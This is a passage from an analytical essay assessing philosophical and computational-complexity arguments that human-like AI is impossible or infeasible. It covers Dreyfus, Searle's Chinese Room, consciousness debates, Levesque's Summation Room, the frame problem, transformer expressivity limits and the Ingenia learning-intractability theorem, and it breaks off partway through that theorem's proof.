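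Chess is the best-known test of Hubert Dreyfus's views. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he said that no computer could yet play a decent game, and wryly reported that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* records his loss to a program by Richard Greenblatt. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

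Dreyfus's remark about chess was a fair description of the programs of the time, and it included the word "yet". The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1967, three decades too early. But Deep Blue's success counts against the idea that a machine needs an expert's intuition to play like an expert, because it examined vast numbers of positions instead. Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters think while underestimating what a machine could achieve by other means.

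Systems that learn raise a different problem for Dreyfus's argument. Nobody has written down rules for recognising a face, but a neural network can learn to do it from examples. The computer running the network still follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for identifying noses or eyes. Turing had made a similar point when he said that laws could govern what people do even if people follow no rulebook. Dreyfus's argument works best against programs that need a person to state what an expert knows. It doesn't show that a program can't acquire the same skill in a form nobody can read.

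According to the encyclopedia article, the historian Daniel Crevier thought time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive, and Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over". He had a good claim to have won the argument about handwritten rules. But his 1965 conclusion looks too strong now that neural networks have succeeded on ordinary digital computers, which he thought were the wrong sort of machine.

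Landgrebe and Smith try to extend the point to learning systems. They say practical intelligence operates below consciousness, so nobody could supply the data to train a machine in it. But people learn to ride a bicycle by trying, falling off and adjusting, without a written record of someone else's unconscious knowledge. Roli and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that can learn a fast, stable gait in much the same way, using the forces it senses from the ground. Learning to run a household or comfort a friend is very different from learning to walk, and it might take a robot years of practice and depend on people being willing to deal with it. If so, the difficulty would be getting enough experience, which is a different problem from being unable to write the rules.

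## Would a program that behaves like a person still lack something?

The obstacles considered so far would either keep a program from doing everything people can do or keep us from writing such a program. The philosopher John Searle objected to computationalism on other grounds. He argued that even if a program answered questions exactly as a person would, a computer running it would understand nothing. His argument doesn't imply that such a program would fail, so building one that works wouldn't refute him.

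Understanding and consciousness may also be separable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone could think a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog without understanding language. Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding. By 2010 he was also presenting it as an argument about consciousness, which, according to the encyclopedia, the original doesn't directly support.

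### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though that detail isn't in the story. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

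Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested the strong claim by imagining himself doing the computer's work:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room. People pass him batches of Chinese writing that they call background information, a story and questions, but he doesn't know this.
2. He has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing some back. The people outside call the rules a program and the symbols he returns answers.
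3. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. (He also answers questions in English, which he does understand.)
5. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
6. So running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

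This shows that the man doesn't understand, but a process inside him still might. A processor that only moves and compares numbers can run a program that plays chess. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. None of them would understand English, and they would find it hard to believe that together they produced someone who did, even though they did produce him.

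Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle to write after which. But the two sides disagree about whether that is all it knows. Searle was right that his critics can't settle the matter by pointing to the correct answers, since that assumes behaviour is enough for understanding.

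The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle took this as a concession that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, not knowing that some of the symbols he received came from the camera and that some he handed back moved the arms. Putting the computer in a robot does at least answer the complaint that its symbols are connected only to other symbols, and Searle's response again concerns only what the man inside knows.

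Searle gave a similar answer to the suggestion that a program could simulate every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man reproducing the pattern of signals by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the signals without the brain's power to produce understanding. He could therefore accept that a computer can simulate a brain and still deny that the simulation would have a mind.

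### Could the rule book exist?

The computer scientists Ian Parberry, Hector Levesque and Stuart Shieber have all used complexity theory to argue that thought experiments of this kind mislead us, because we have to imagine a rule book too large to exist. Levesque makes the point in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* with a task much simpler than speaking Chinese.

In his "Summation Room", a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the total. Book A lists every answer. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. If this book could exist, someone who didn't know how to add could find every correct total by following the numbers through it.

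But Book A would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Even if the universe had 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, as Levesque assumes (the usual estimate is nearer 10<sup>80</sup>), each atom would have to store 10<sup>100</sup> numbers. A partial book would be almost useless. With 10<sup>20</sup> entries, about the most anyone could store when Levesque was writing, it would have a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

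Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table of the sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a procedure for using it:

1. Start with the rightmost digits of the twenty numbers. Use the table to add them one at a time to a running total.
2. Write down the last digit of the total and carry the rest to the next column.
3. Do the same for each column, moving left. At the last column, write down the whole total.

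If the rightmost digits come to 93, for example, the reader writes 3 and carries 9. No column can come to more than 199, even with the carried amount, so the reader never has to deal with large numbers. Anyone who memorises this book has learned to add, although they may not know that it is called addition.

Levesque also considers a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. Someone who used it to total twenty numbers would still have to keep a running total and carry, so he counts this as adding. If the task were only to add two such numbers, they could look up the answer in one step and learn nothing. For tasks too large to look up, he claims that any working method must take the numbers apart, deal with the pieces and combine the results, and that we would call it addition. This is a plausible claim about how we use the word, though he doesn't prove it.

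He admits that for Chinese "we can only wave our hands" about the book. But he thinks a book that could handle open-ended conversation would have to teach its reader Chinese, because such conversation is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers.

Levesque's argument gives us a good reason to take correct answers seriously, because a system with limited memory that answers correctly across an enormous range of questions must be working most of the answers out. It also gives us a reason to distrust our first reaction to the room, which is that nothing in it would understand. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. At one a second, a person would need over 6,000 years to do these by hand. We have no experience of anything like that, so it's hard to know how much weight to give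 our reaction.

But Searle could accept all this, because he said that his argument applied to any program, and a short program is still a set of rules for manipulating symbols. He could also say that adding differs from understanding a language. Suppose Book B used unfamiliar shapes for the digits. A reader could produce correct totals without knowing that the shapes stood for numbers. Levesque accepts this and still says the reader knows how to add. But knowing that a symbol stands for hamburgers seems to be part of understanding Chinese. Levesque's argument makes it likely that the man in the room would acquire a real ability, but Searle can still deny that this ability amounts to understanding, let alone consciousness.

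### Living tissue or the right organisation?

Searle thought that brains produce understanding because of their particular biology, a view known as biological naturalism. He left open whether other materials could too, and said this was a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He also allowed that people might build a machine that thinks, if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he thought that running a program would not be enough to give it those powers, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

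The comparison with rain may not hold for understanding. A computer that simulates someone adding up a bill produces a real total, and if understanding is more like adding than like rain, simulating it might be enough to produce it. I find the comparison more persuasive for consciousness, because it's less obvious that being in pain is just a matter of carrying out a procedure.

Campero and colleagues describe a recent version of the biological view from the neuroscientist Anil Seth. He believes consciousness may be limited to living things because it is grounded in the body's need to regulate itself. We can separate a computer's software from its hardware, but Seth argues that we can't separate a mind from its body in the same way, because this regulation runs through every level of an organism.

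*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) recounts a disagreement over whether conversation is evidence of consciousness. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that Anthropic's Claude was conscious, largely because he found its side of their long conversations subtle and intelligent. Seth objected that Dawkins was confusing intelligence with consciousness, and that fluent language is no longer a reliable sign of experience because AI systems can produce it in other ways. This is a good objection to Dawkins's evidence, but it doesn't establish that Claude has no experience.

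Bishop and Nasuto think that living tissue isn't enough for consciousness either. Nasuto and others connected a culture of rat neurons to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and helped to steer it, but the researchers saw no evidence of independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that consciousness requires a whole organism that keeps producing its own parts and so has something at stake. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the culture also lacked most of a brain's organisation, and someone who thinks consciousness depends on that organisation would expect the same result.

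Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, much as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. David Chalmers defends a version of it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before and still says that colours look vivid. If consciousness depended on living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement without the person mentioning it. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that the person would still be conscious.

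The philosopher Rosa Cao objects that no such replacement parts could exist. According to Campero and colleagues, she points out that a neuron responds to many chemicals as well as to electrical signals, and constantly remodels its own connections. If a silicon part can't do all this, replacing the neurons would change other things too, and the thought experiment is much less convincing. Functionalism could still be true, but the organisation that matters might extend down to the chemistry, and a program would then have to reproduce far more detail.

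Ned Block objected to functionalism by imagining the population of China phoning one another in the same pattern as the signals in the brain of someone in pain. It seems absurd that the population as a whole could be in pain when no individual was. But Cole's neurons would have had the same reaction about the person they belonged to, and they would have been wrong, so it isn't clear how far we should trust it.

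Bishop and Nasuto also argue that a computation exists only in relation to an observer. They describe a circuit whose output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true when both inputs are true. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when either input is. The circuit is the same in both cases, so they conclude that the computation it performs depends on how we label the voltages. Therefore, they argue, a computation can't be what makes something conscious.

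The researcher Ryota Kanai replies that some voltages cause others whether or not anybody labels them, so consciousness could depend on this causal pattern. Bishop and Nasuto respond that "the right causal pattern" is an abstract category, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. By that standard, "an organism that maintains itself" is an abstract category too, so their objection seems to apply equally to their own view.

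### What each objection targets

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to conscious AI by two questions. The first is whether the objection concerns what a system does, the method it uses, or what it is physically like. The second is how much the objection would rule out. Some are aimed only at computational functionalism, the view that a system's computational organisation determines whether it is conscious. Others make consciousness in a digital computer unlikely in practice, or impossible. These are some of their examples:

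| What the objection concerns | Example | What it would mean for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Consciousness requires an uncomputable ability | Consciousness is impossible |
| Inputs and outputs | The necessary computation takes too many steps | Consciousness is unlikely in practice |
| Method | The timing of each step matters | Consciousness remains possible |
| Method | Only analogue processing will do | Consciousness is impossible |
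| Physical make-up | Biological complexity, including Seth's view | Consciousness is unlikely in practice |
| Physical make-up | Consciousness comes from life's ability to produce itself | Consciousness is not directly ruled out |
| Physical make-up | Consciousness depends on the brain's electromagnetic field | Consciousness is impossible |

They don't classify the Chinese Room, because they think the right category depends on whether Searle was attacking particular kinds of program or all programs. His paper seems clear that he meant all programs. But he denied only that a machine could think solely because of its program, so a computer might still be conscious because of its hardware. His argument would then belong with those that leave digital consciousness possible.

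A computation that isn't enough for consciousness on its own might still be part of what makes some machine conscious. The philosopher Ron Chrisley uses motor racing to show how easily people overlook this possibility. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, because the driver also needs skill and a good pit crew, but people do win in McLarens.

Only three of the 14 objections concern inputs and outputs. The others could be correct even if a program behaved exactly as a person does. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another, and it implies that a network whose signals only travel forwards is never conscious. Such a network can still carry out any input–output function, so under the theory an unconscious system could do whatever a conscious one does.

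### Could consciousness make a difference to performance?

At the end of their paper, Bishop and Nasuto argue that a lack of consciousness would limit what a program can do. If consciousness affects the physical world, they say, no system that only computes can reproduce everything a conscious person does. They conclude that computation alone can't achieve human-level AI, by which they mean fully replicating human intelligence in every area of life.

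This conclusion needs four premises:

1. Consciousness affects what people do.
2. A system that only computes is not conscious.
3. Nothing unconscious could produce the same behaviour.
4. The behaviour in question is part of human intelligence.

The first premise is plausible, since people seem to talk about their pains because they feel them, though Bishop and Nasuto claim only that it may be true. Functionalists deny the second. The third is the weakest, because very different things can have the same effect. If pain makes someone drop a hot pan, a robot with a heat sensor can drop it too.

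Bishop and Nasuto mention three ways consciousness might affect the brain, without claiming that any is correct. One is Penrose and Hameroff's theory about microtubules. Another is the proposal by the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles that a non-physical mind selects among the outcomes physics allows at nerve endings, which release their chemical signals only with a certain probability. The cognitive scientist Tom Froese similarly suggests that consciousness acts when physics leaves several futures open.

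Even if one of these accounts is right, a program might match the behaviour. As with Penrose's theory of collapse, it would fail only if the outcomes followed a pattern that no program could reproduce, and nothing in Bishop and Nasuto's description of Eccles's or Froese's account requires such a pattern.

They also appeal to work by the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie. They say it proves that no machine, however many components engineers add, can be organised like an organism, which produces and maintains its own parts. They compare this to drawing a curve with short straight lines, which can approximate the curve as closely as we like but never become curved. This may explain why a computer isn't an organism, but a program needs only a close approximation to match behaviour.

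Bishop and Nasuto's conclusion also fits badly with an example from earlier in their paper. To show that behaviour doesn't prove the presence of a mind, they describe a "zombie mouse" that finds food and avoids predators exactly as a real mouse does but has no inner life. If such a mouse is possible, something unconscious can do everything a conscious mouse does. To show that people are different, they would have to identify something that people do and no unconscious system could. They say some human capabilities depend on having a living body with something at stake, but they don't name a task that a computer would fail.

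## Is thinking like a human too hard for any feasible computer?

A program for human thought would be useless if each reply took longer than the age of the universe. Several critics have argued that thinking requires too much computation for any real computer. Their arguments are about the computation needed to run the program, not to find it. These critics have to explain how a brain with about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections between them can hold a conversation.

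### The combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine pieces of it grows far faster. A theorem-proving program with ten possible inferences at each step has 10<sup>20</sup> possible chains of twenty steps.

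Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when programmers supplied a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem. One of his examples was DENDRAL, which worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer readings. He called such programs "heuristic" and thought their success was a setback for the bolder hopes for AI, because they depended on human intelligence. An introduction to a later edition of his report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted almost a decade.

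McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had expected too much from general-purpose heuristics. He also argued that how a problem is solved depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead for both people and computers, and people also have to pick out what is relevant from everything they know. If people avoid the explosion, there must be some way to avoid it, and a program might use it too.

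Some of Lighthill's examples no longer hold. He thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach", and that a machine could learn to recognise words from different speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Phones now recognise handwriting, and they recognise large vocabularies from different speakers. The combinatorial explosion is a real obstacle for any program or person that tries every combination, but these tasks turned out not to require that.

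### Would a long conversation cost exponentially more?

Aaronson conjectures on Penrose's behalf that the computation needed to pass the Turing test grows exponentially with the length of the test. If it doubled with each extra minute, an hour-long test would need more than 10<sup>17</sup> times as much computation as a one-minute test.

Penrose's conclusion that software can't reproduce human thought would hold in practice if brains did something that ordinary computers could imitate only with exponentially more computation. Quantum computers seem to do such things, but there is little evidence that the brain is a quantum computer.

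Nobody can currently prove the conjecture. Aaronson describes three known barriers to proving even that P and NP differ, each ruling out a large class of possible proofs. Supporters of AI can explain the lack of a proof by saying that the brain is itself an efficient computer and the conjecture is false, but they can't prove that either. The most direct refutation would be an efficient program that passed the test, though a sceptic could always ask for a longer test. Still, the work a typical language model does to read a text grows roughly with the square of the text's length. If such a model kept passing as the conversations got longer, the conjecture would be very hard to believe.

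According to Aaronson, it would be excellent evidence that thinking like a human is too hard for any feasible computer if people could quickly solve the hardest problems in NP. Anyone who could do that could also factor enormous numbers quickly, but people are worse at factoring than computers. The problems that complexity theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for machines.

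People might instead be good at something unrelated to those problems, such as writing poetry. In that case, no efficient program could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing it would be a problem in NP. Or people might be unusually good at noticing patterns. We can see immediately that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes if each hole holds only one, but large classes of automated reasoning methods need exponentially many steps to prove this kind of statement from a logical formula, because they keep trying new arrangements of pigeons.

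A program that counts the pigeons and the holes avoids this difficulty. Aaronson therefore says that anyone who relies on this human talent must explain which patterns people can detect and why no efficient program could detect them. That would be hard, because a critic who described a pattern exactly would have largely explained to a programmer how to find it.

### The frame problem

Fodor's argument is about a more ordinary ability, deciding which of our beliefs to change when something happens and which to leave alone. If you carry a cup to the sink, the spoon in it moves too, but the cup stays the same colour and the price of tea doesn't change. AI researchers called this the frame problem when they began to write programs that reasoned about actions. With 1,000 facts and 100 possible actions, a program might need nearly 100,000 statements just to record what each action leaves unchanged.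 Programmers can avoid most of these by having the program assume that an action changes only what they have listed as its effects.

Fodor worried about a harder version, in which nobody has made such a list and any belief might matter. News of a strike at a distant port may affect whether you expect to bake a cake on Saturday, if you also know that your vanilla comes from there. Checking beliefs one at a time would be fairly quick, but some matter only in combination, and 100 beliefs have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. A rule of thumb for ignoring most of these would have to identify the relevant ones, which is the original problem.

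Guerzhoy notes that the problem is intractable in general, but Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly. Someone can know that a bridge is closed and still set off towards it. Fodor's concession seems important to me because a program that missed relevant facts about as often as people do would be good enough, and nobody has shown that it would have to be slow.

Researchers have found similar difficulties in many theories of thinking. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2018) lists reportedly intractable theories of vision, language, decision-making, planning and belief. One concerns STRIPS, a simple formal language for planning that describes each action by the conditions it requires and the facts it makes true or false. Fifty yes-or-no facts allow about 10<sup>15</sup> situations, and a plan might have to pass through a great many of them. Tom Bylander showed in 1994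 that finding out whether a plan exists is NP-hard.

Bayesian inference updates the probabilities of different possibilities given new evidence. If fifty uncertain facts are all related, the obvious method adds up the probabilities of about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference of this kind is NP-hard.

If P and NP differ, these results apply to all software, but they only rule out a program that quickly finds the exact answer to every problem the theory allows. They would show a human advantage only if people could do this.

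### Brains are finite too

Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from such results. Her tractable cognition thesis is that "only tractably computable functions describe cognitive systems", because brains have limited space and time and so can't solve intractable problems either. On this view, if a theory implies that people solve an intractable problem, the theory is wrong about what people do, and the hardness result isn't evidence that machines can't do what people do.

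When a theory implies that people compute an intractable function, many cognitive scientists keep the theory and suggest that people use heuristics to compute it. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue that this doesn't work and that researchers should revise the theory instead. If the function is intractable, a heuristic that is always fast must sometimes give a different answer, so someone who uses it is computing a different function. For example, if shoppers compare a few promising combinations of purchases and choose the best of those, researchers should describe them as doing that rather than as finding the best possible combination.

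The answer also depends on how we define "tractable". Van Rooij (2008) argues that the usual definition, which allows no exponential growth, might exclude true theories. She proposes allowing such growth in features of the problem that stay small in practice. For example, suppose a method takes 2<sup>k</sup> × n steps, where n is the number of facts and k is the number of conflicting goals. With 1,000 facts and ten conflicting goals, it needs about a million steps. A method that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps would need 2<sup>1000</sup>, too many for any feasible computer.

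*Tractability and the computational mind* reviews experiments on how people categorise things, interpret language and reason about other people. In several cases the usual definition fails and van Rooij's works. But in one case of social reasoning, the problems people find harder aren't the computationally harder ones, so complexity theory doesn't fully predict what people find difficult.

Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, apply van Rooij's thesis to AI, since computers are finite too. This is encouraging for engineers because it suggests that there is a feasible way to do whatever people do. But this assumes that an ordinary computer can imitate the brain's steps with a reasonable amount of time and memory, which is false if Aaronson's conjecture is right. The thesis is therefore a good reply to Fodor and to the results about planning and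 inference, but it doesn't rule out an exponential gap between brains and computers. To show that such a gap exists, we would need evidence about how neurons work.

Researchers have proposed that people keep thinking tractable by using limited resources well, by choosing from a set of simple rules, or by having many specialised modules. Each proposal relies on evolution to supply the right shortcuts. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this only moves the intractability from thinking to evolution. If they are right, the shortcuts could still take little computation to run, but they would be hard to find.

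### Worst cases and practical cases

The travelling-salesman problem shows how much the worst case can differ from practice. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, and there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible routes through 20 cities. In 2006, a team used the Concorde program to solve a case in which the "cities" were 85,900 locations on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but the team proved that none was shorter than theirs.

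A solver of this kind never goes through the routes one by one:

1. It starts with a good route, which another program may have found by repeatedly making small improvements.
2. It solves an easier version of the problem that relaxes some of the rules, for example by letting a trip include half of a link between two cities. Relaxing the rules can only shorten the best trip, so no real route can be shorter than this answer.
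3. It puts back some of the rules, which pushes this minimum length up.
4. When that stops helping, it splits the problem into cases, such as routes that use a certain link and routes that don't. It discards any case whose minimum is at least as long as the route it already has.
5. When no cases are left, it has proved that no route is shorter than the best one found.

The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, which is a lot of computing but was feasible. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst case.

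Some problems seem hard for computers in practice. lazygraduatestudent, a complexity researcher writing on an internet forum, gives the example of working out who would win a game of Go from a random position if both sides played perfectly. Even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not be able to do it. But a program doesn't have to solve Go to beat people at it, because people can't solve it either. The same applies to the rest of intelligence. To show that human-level thinking takes too much computation, a critic would have to find problems that people solve well and explain why every program would be slow on those cases.

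### What one pass through a language model can do

Another group of results concerns language models, which read text as tokens (words or parts of words) and produce replies one token at a time. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, which passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

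William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that anything a transformer can compute in a single pass, assuming it stores numbers with realistic precision, can also be computed by a circuit of fixed depth whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. Such circuits can multiply long numbers, but most theorists believe, though they can't prove, that the circuits can't follow an arbitrarily long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. For example, a transformer might be told which of five cups hides a ball and given a list of swaps. If the theorists are right, no fixed transformer could name the final cup in one pass for lists of every length.

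A person could solve this easily by noting where the ball is after each swap. A language model can do the same by writing down each position, because every new token begins another pass that can use what it has written so far. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes these intermediate tokens as the way a model carries the state of a computation from one pass to the next. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), theorists have found that intermediate tokens can increase what a transformer can compute, depending on how many it may write. One method of generating them makes the transformer as powerful as a universal Turing machine. The circuit limit therefore applies to a transformer that has to answer in one pass, but not to one that can work through the problem first, or to software in general.

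Intermediate steps can go wrong, and they require more computing. *Understanding LLM Failures* notes that a written step may be false and that later passes may ignore it. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) starts from the limited amount of information a transformer can process accurately while producing one token. For some problems, it derives a minimum number of reasoning tokens that grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Each token also takes more computing as the text gets longer, so the total computing grows at least with the square of the problem's size. A problem ten times bigger would need at least a hundred times as much computing. That would be expensive for a company running these models, but this lower limit grows far more slowly than the exponential in Aaronson's conjecture.

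Models can avoid some of this computation by using other software. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compares a model that works through a repetitive calculation in words with one that writes a short program and runs it. The number of tokens grows with the number of repetitions when the model works in words, but the program takes a few dozen tokens however many times it repeats the calculation.

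### Must language models fail at hard tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a stronger claim about language models and the agents that companies build from them. They argue as follows:

1. Given N tokens of text, a language model performs about N<sup>2</sup> × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The total depends on how long the prompt is, not on how hard the question is. One small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt.
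2. By a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, some problems can't be solved without more time than any given limit allows.
3. A model therefore can't correctly carry out a task that needs more than N<sup>2</sup> × d operations.
4. Checking an answer can also take too many operations, so one agent can't in general verify another's work.

They conclude that a model or agent given a task "of complexity O(n<sup>3</sup>) or higher" will unavoidably hallucinate, by which they mean give a false or nonsensical answer, or reach a correct one only by accident. (Here n is smaller than N, and O(n<sup>3</sup>) means that the number of steps grows like the cube of n.)

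The problem is the third step, which ignores the extra operations that a model performs each time it writes another token. A model that needs to do more work can write more before answering. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because each pass still has the same limit. But a computer's processor can carry out long calculations over many cycles, even though it does very little in each one. Their better reason is that models have limited token budgets, which may be much too small for a complex task. That is a practical limit, though, and a larger budget would relax it.

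In their examples, they also tend to confuse how long one method takes with how long the task must take. One task is to count the strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of n. Listing the strings would take exponentially long, but the count is given by the formula n<sup>k</sup>. For two tokens and strings of length ten, that is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Another task is to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly with n.

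Sikka and Sikka's example for verification is the travelling-salesman problem with 20 cities, and they assume that the checker has to compare every route. A method from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. They say they are setting aside such shortcuts, but an agent that can run code can use them.

They also cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 discs take over a million. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles were complex enough.

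The software developer Simon Willison thought the models failed partly because some puzzles were so long that they ran out of tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experiment's setup, and called the failure an "agentic gap" instead of a limit on reasoning. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models began to reason less on the harder puzzles even when they had tokens to spare. Running out of tokens doesn't explain that drop, which may have been a real weakness of those models. It isn't a weakness of software in general, because a program a few lines long can print every move.

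Other researchers have used the halting problem to show that any language model must get some questions wrong. That limit applies to all programs, but it doesn't determine how often the errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that these errors could be very rare in practice.

Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and that researchers are combining models with more rigorous methods. With those concessions, their theorem shows only that any system limited to a fixed amount of work will fail at some tasks that need more, which is also true of people. If each of a brain's 10<sup>14</sup> connections carried ten signals a second, the brain would handle only a few times 10<sup>24</sup> signals in eighty years, so a person could not complete a task that needed 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

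## Is learning to be human-like from data provably infeasible?

A program that thinks like a person might exist and run fast enough, but be too hard to find. Engineers mostly look for such programs using machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no machine learning method can produce human-like AI in a feasible amount of time. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under far better conditions than any real one.

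According to the theorem, finding a program that behaves as people do is intractable. The theorem assumes computationalism, so at least one such program exists, namely whatever people's brains compute. It also allows every candidate program to run quickly, so it doesn't conflict with van Rooij's earlier thesis that brains compute only tractable functions.

### Ingenia's task

Ingenia learns from pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person did in it. A situation is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complicated situations can get. A behaviour is also a string of binary digits. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as time allows from a distribution called D, which fixes how likely each pair is. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K, Ingenia has to find a program of at most K binary digits for an algorithm A such that

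Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, A(s) is what the algorithm does in it, B<sub>s</sub> is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that in any situation a person might do a quarter of all possible things. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n<sup>2</sup>, A would have to act like a person only 25.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which can shrink in the same way.

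The other conditions are just as favorable. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Real engineers, by contrast, train on text from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what circumstances. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

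### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. This time each example is a string of n binary digits with a label, which is 0 or 1. We know in advance that one of two things is true:

1. Some fast program of at most k binary digits predicts the label perfectly.
2. No program of that size, fast or slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. Its success rate is at most 1/2 + 1/2<sup>m</sup>, where m = n<sup>1−c</sup> for some constant c between 0 and 1.

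With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the advantage over a coin flip in the second case is at most one part in 10<sup>30</sup>. The problem is to determine which case holds.

Telling the cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. This follows from a proof that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. A limit of only 1,000 binary digits allows about 2<sup>1000</sup> programs, far too many to test, and failing to find a good one doesn't show that none exists.

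Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as what a person did, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method on these examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples and count how often it gives the right label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
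5. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

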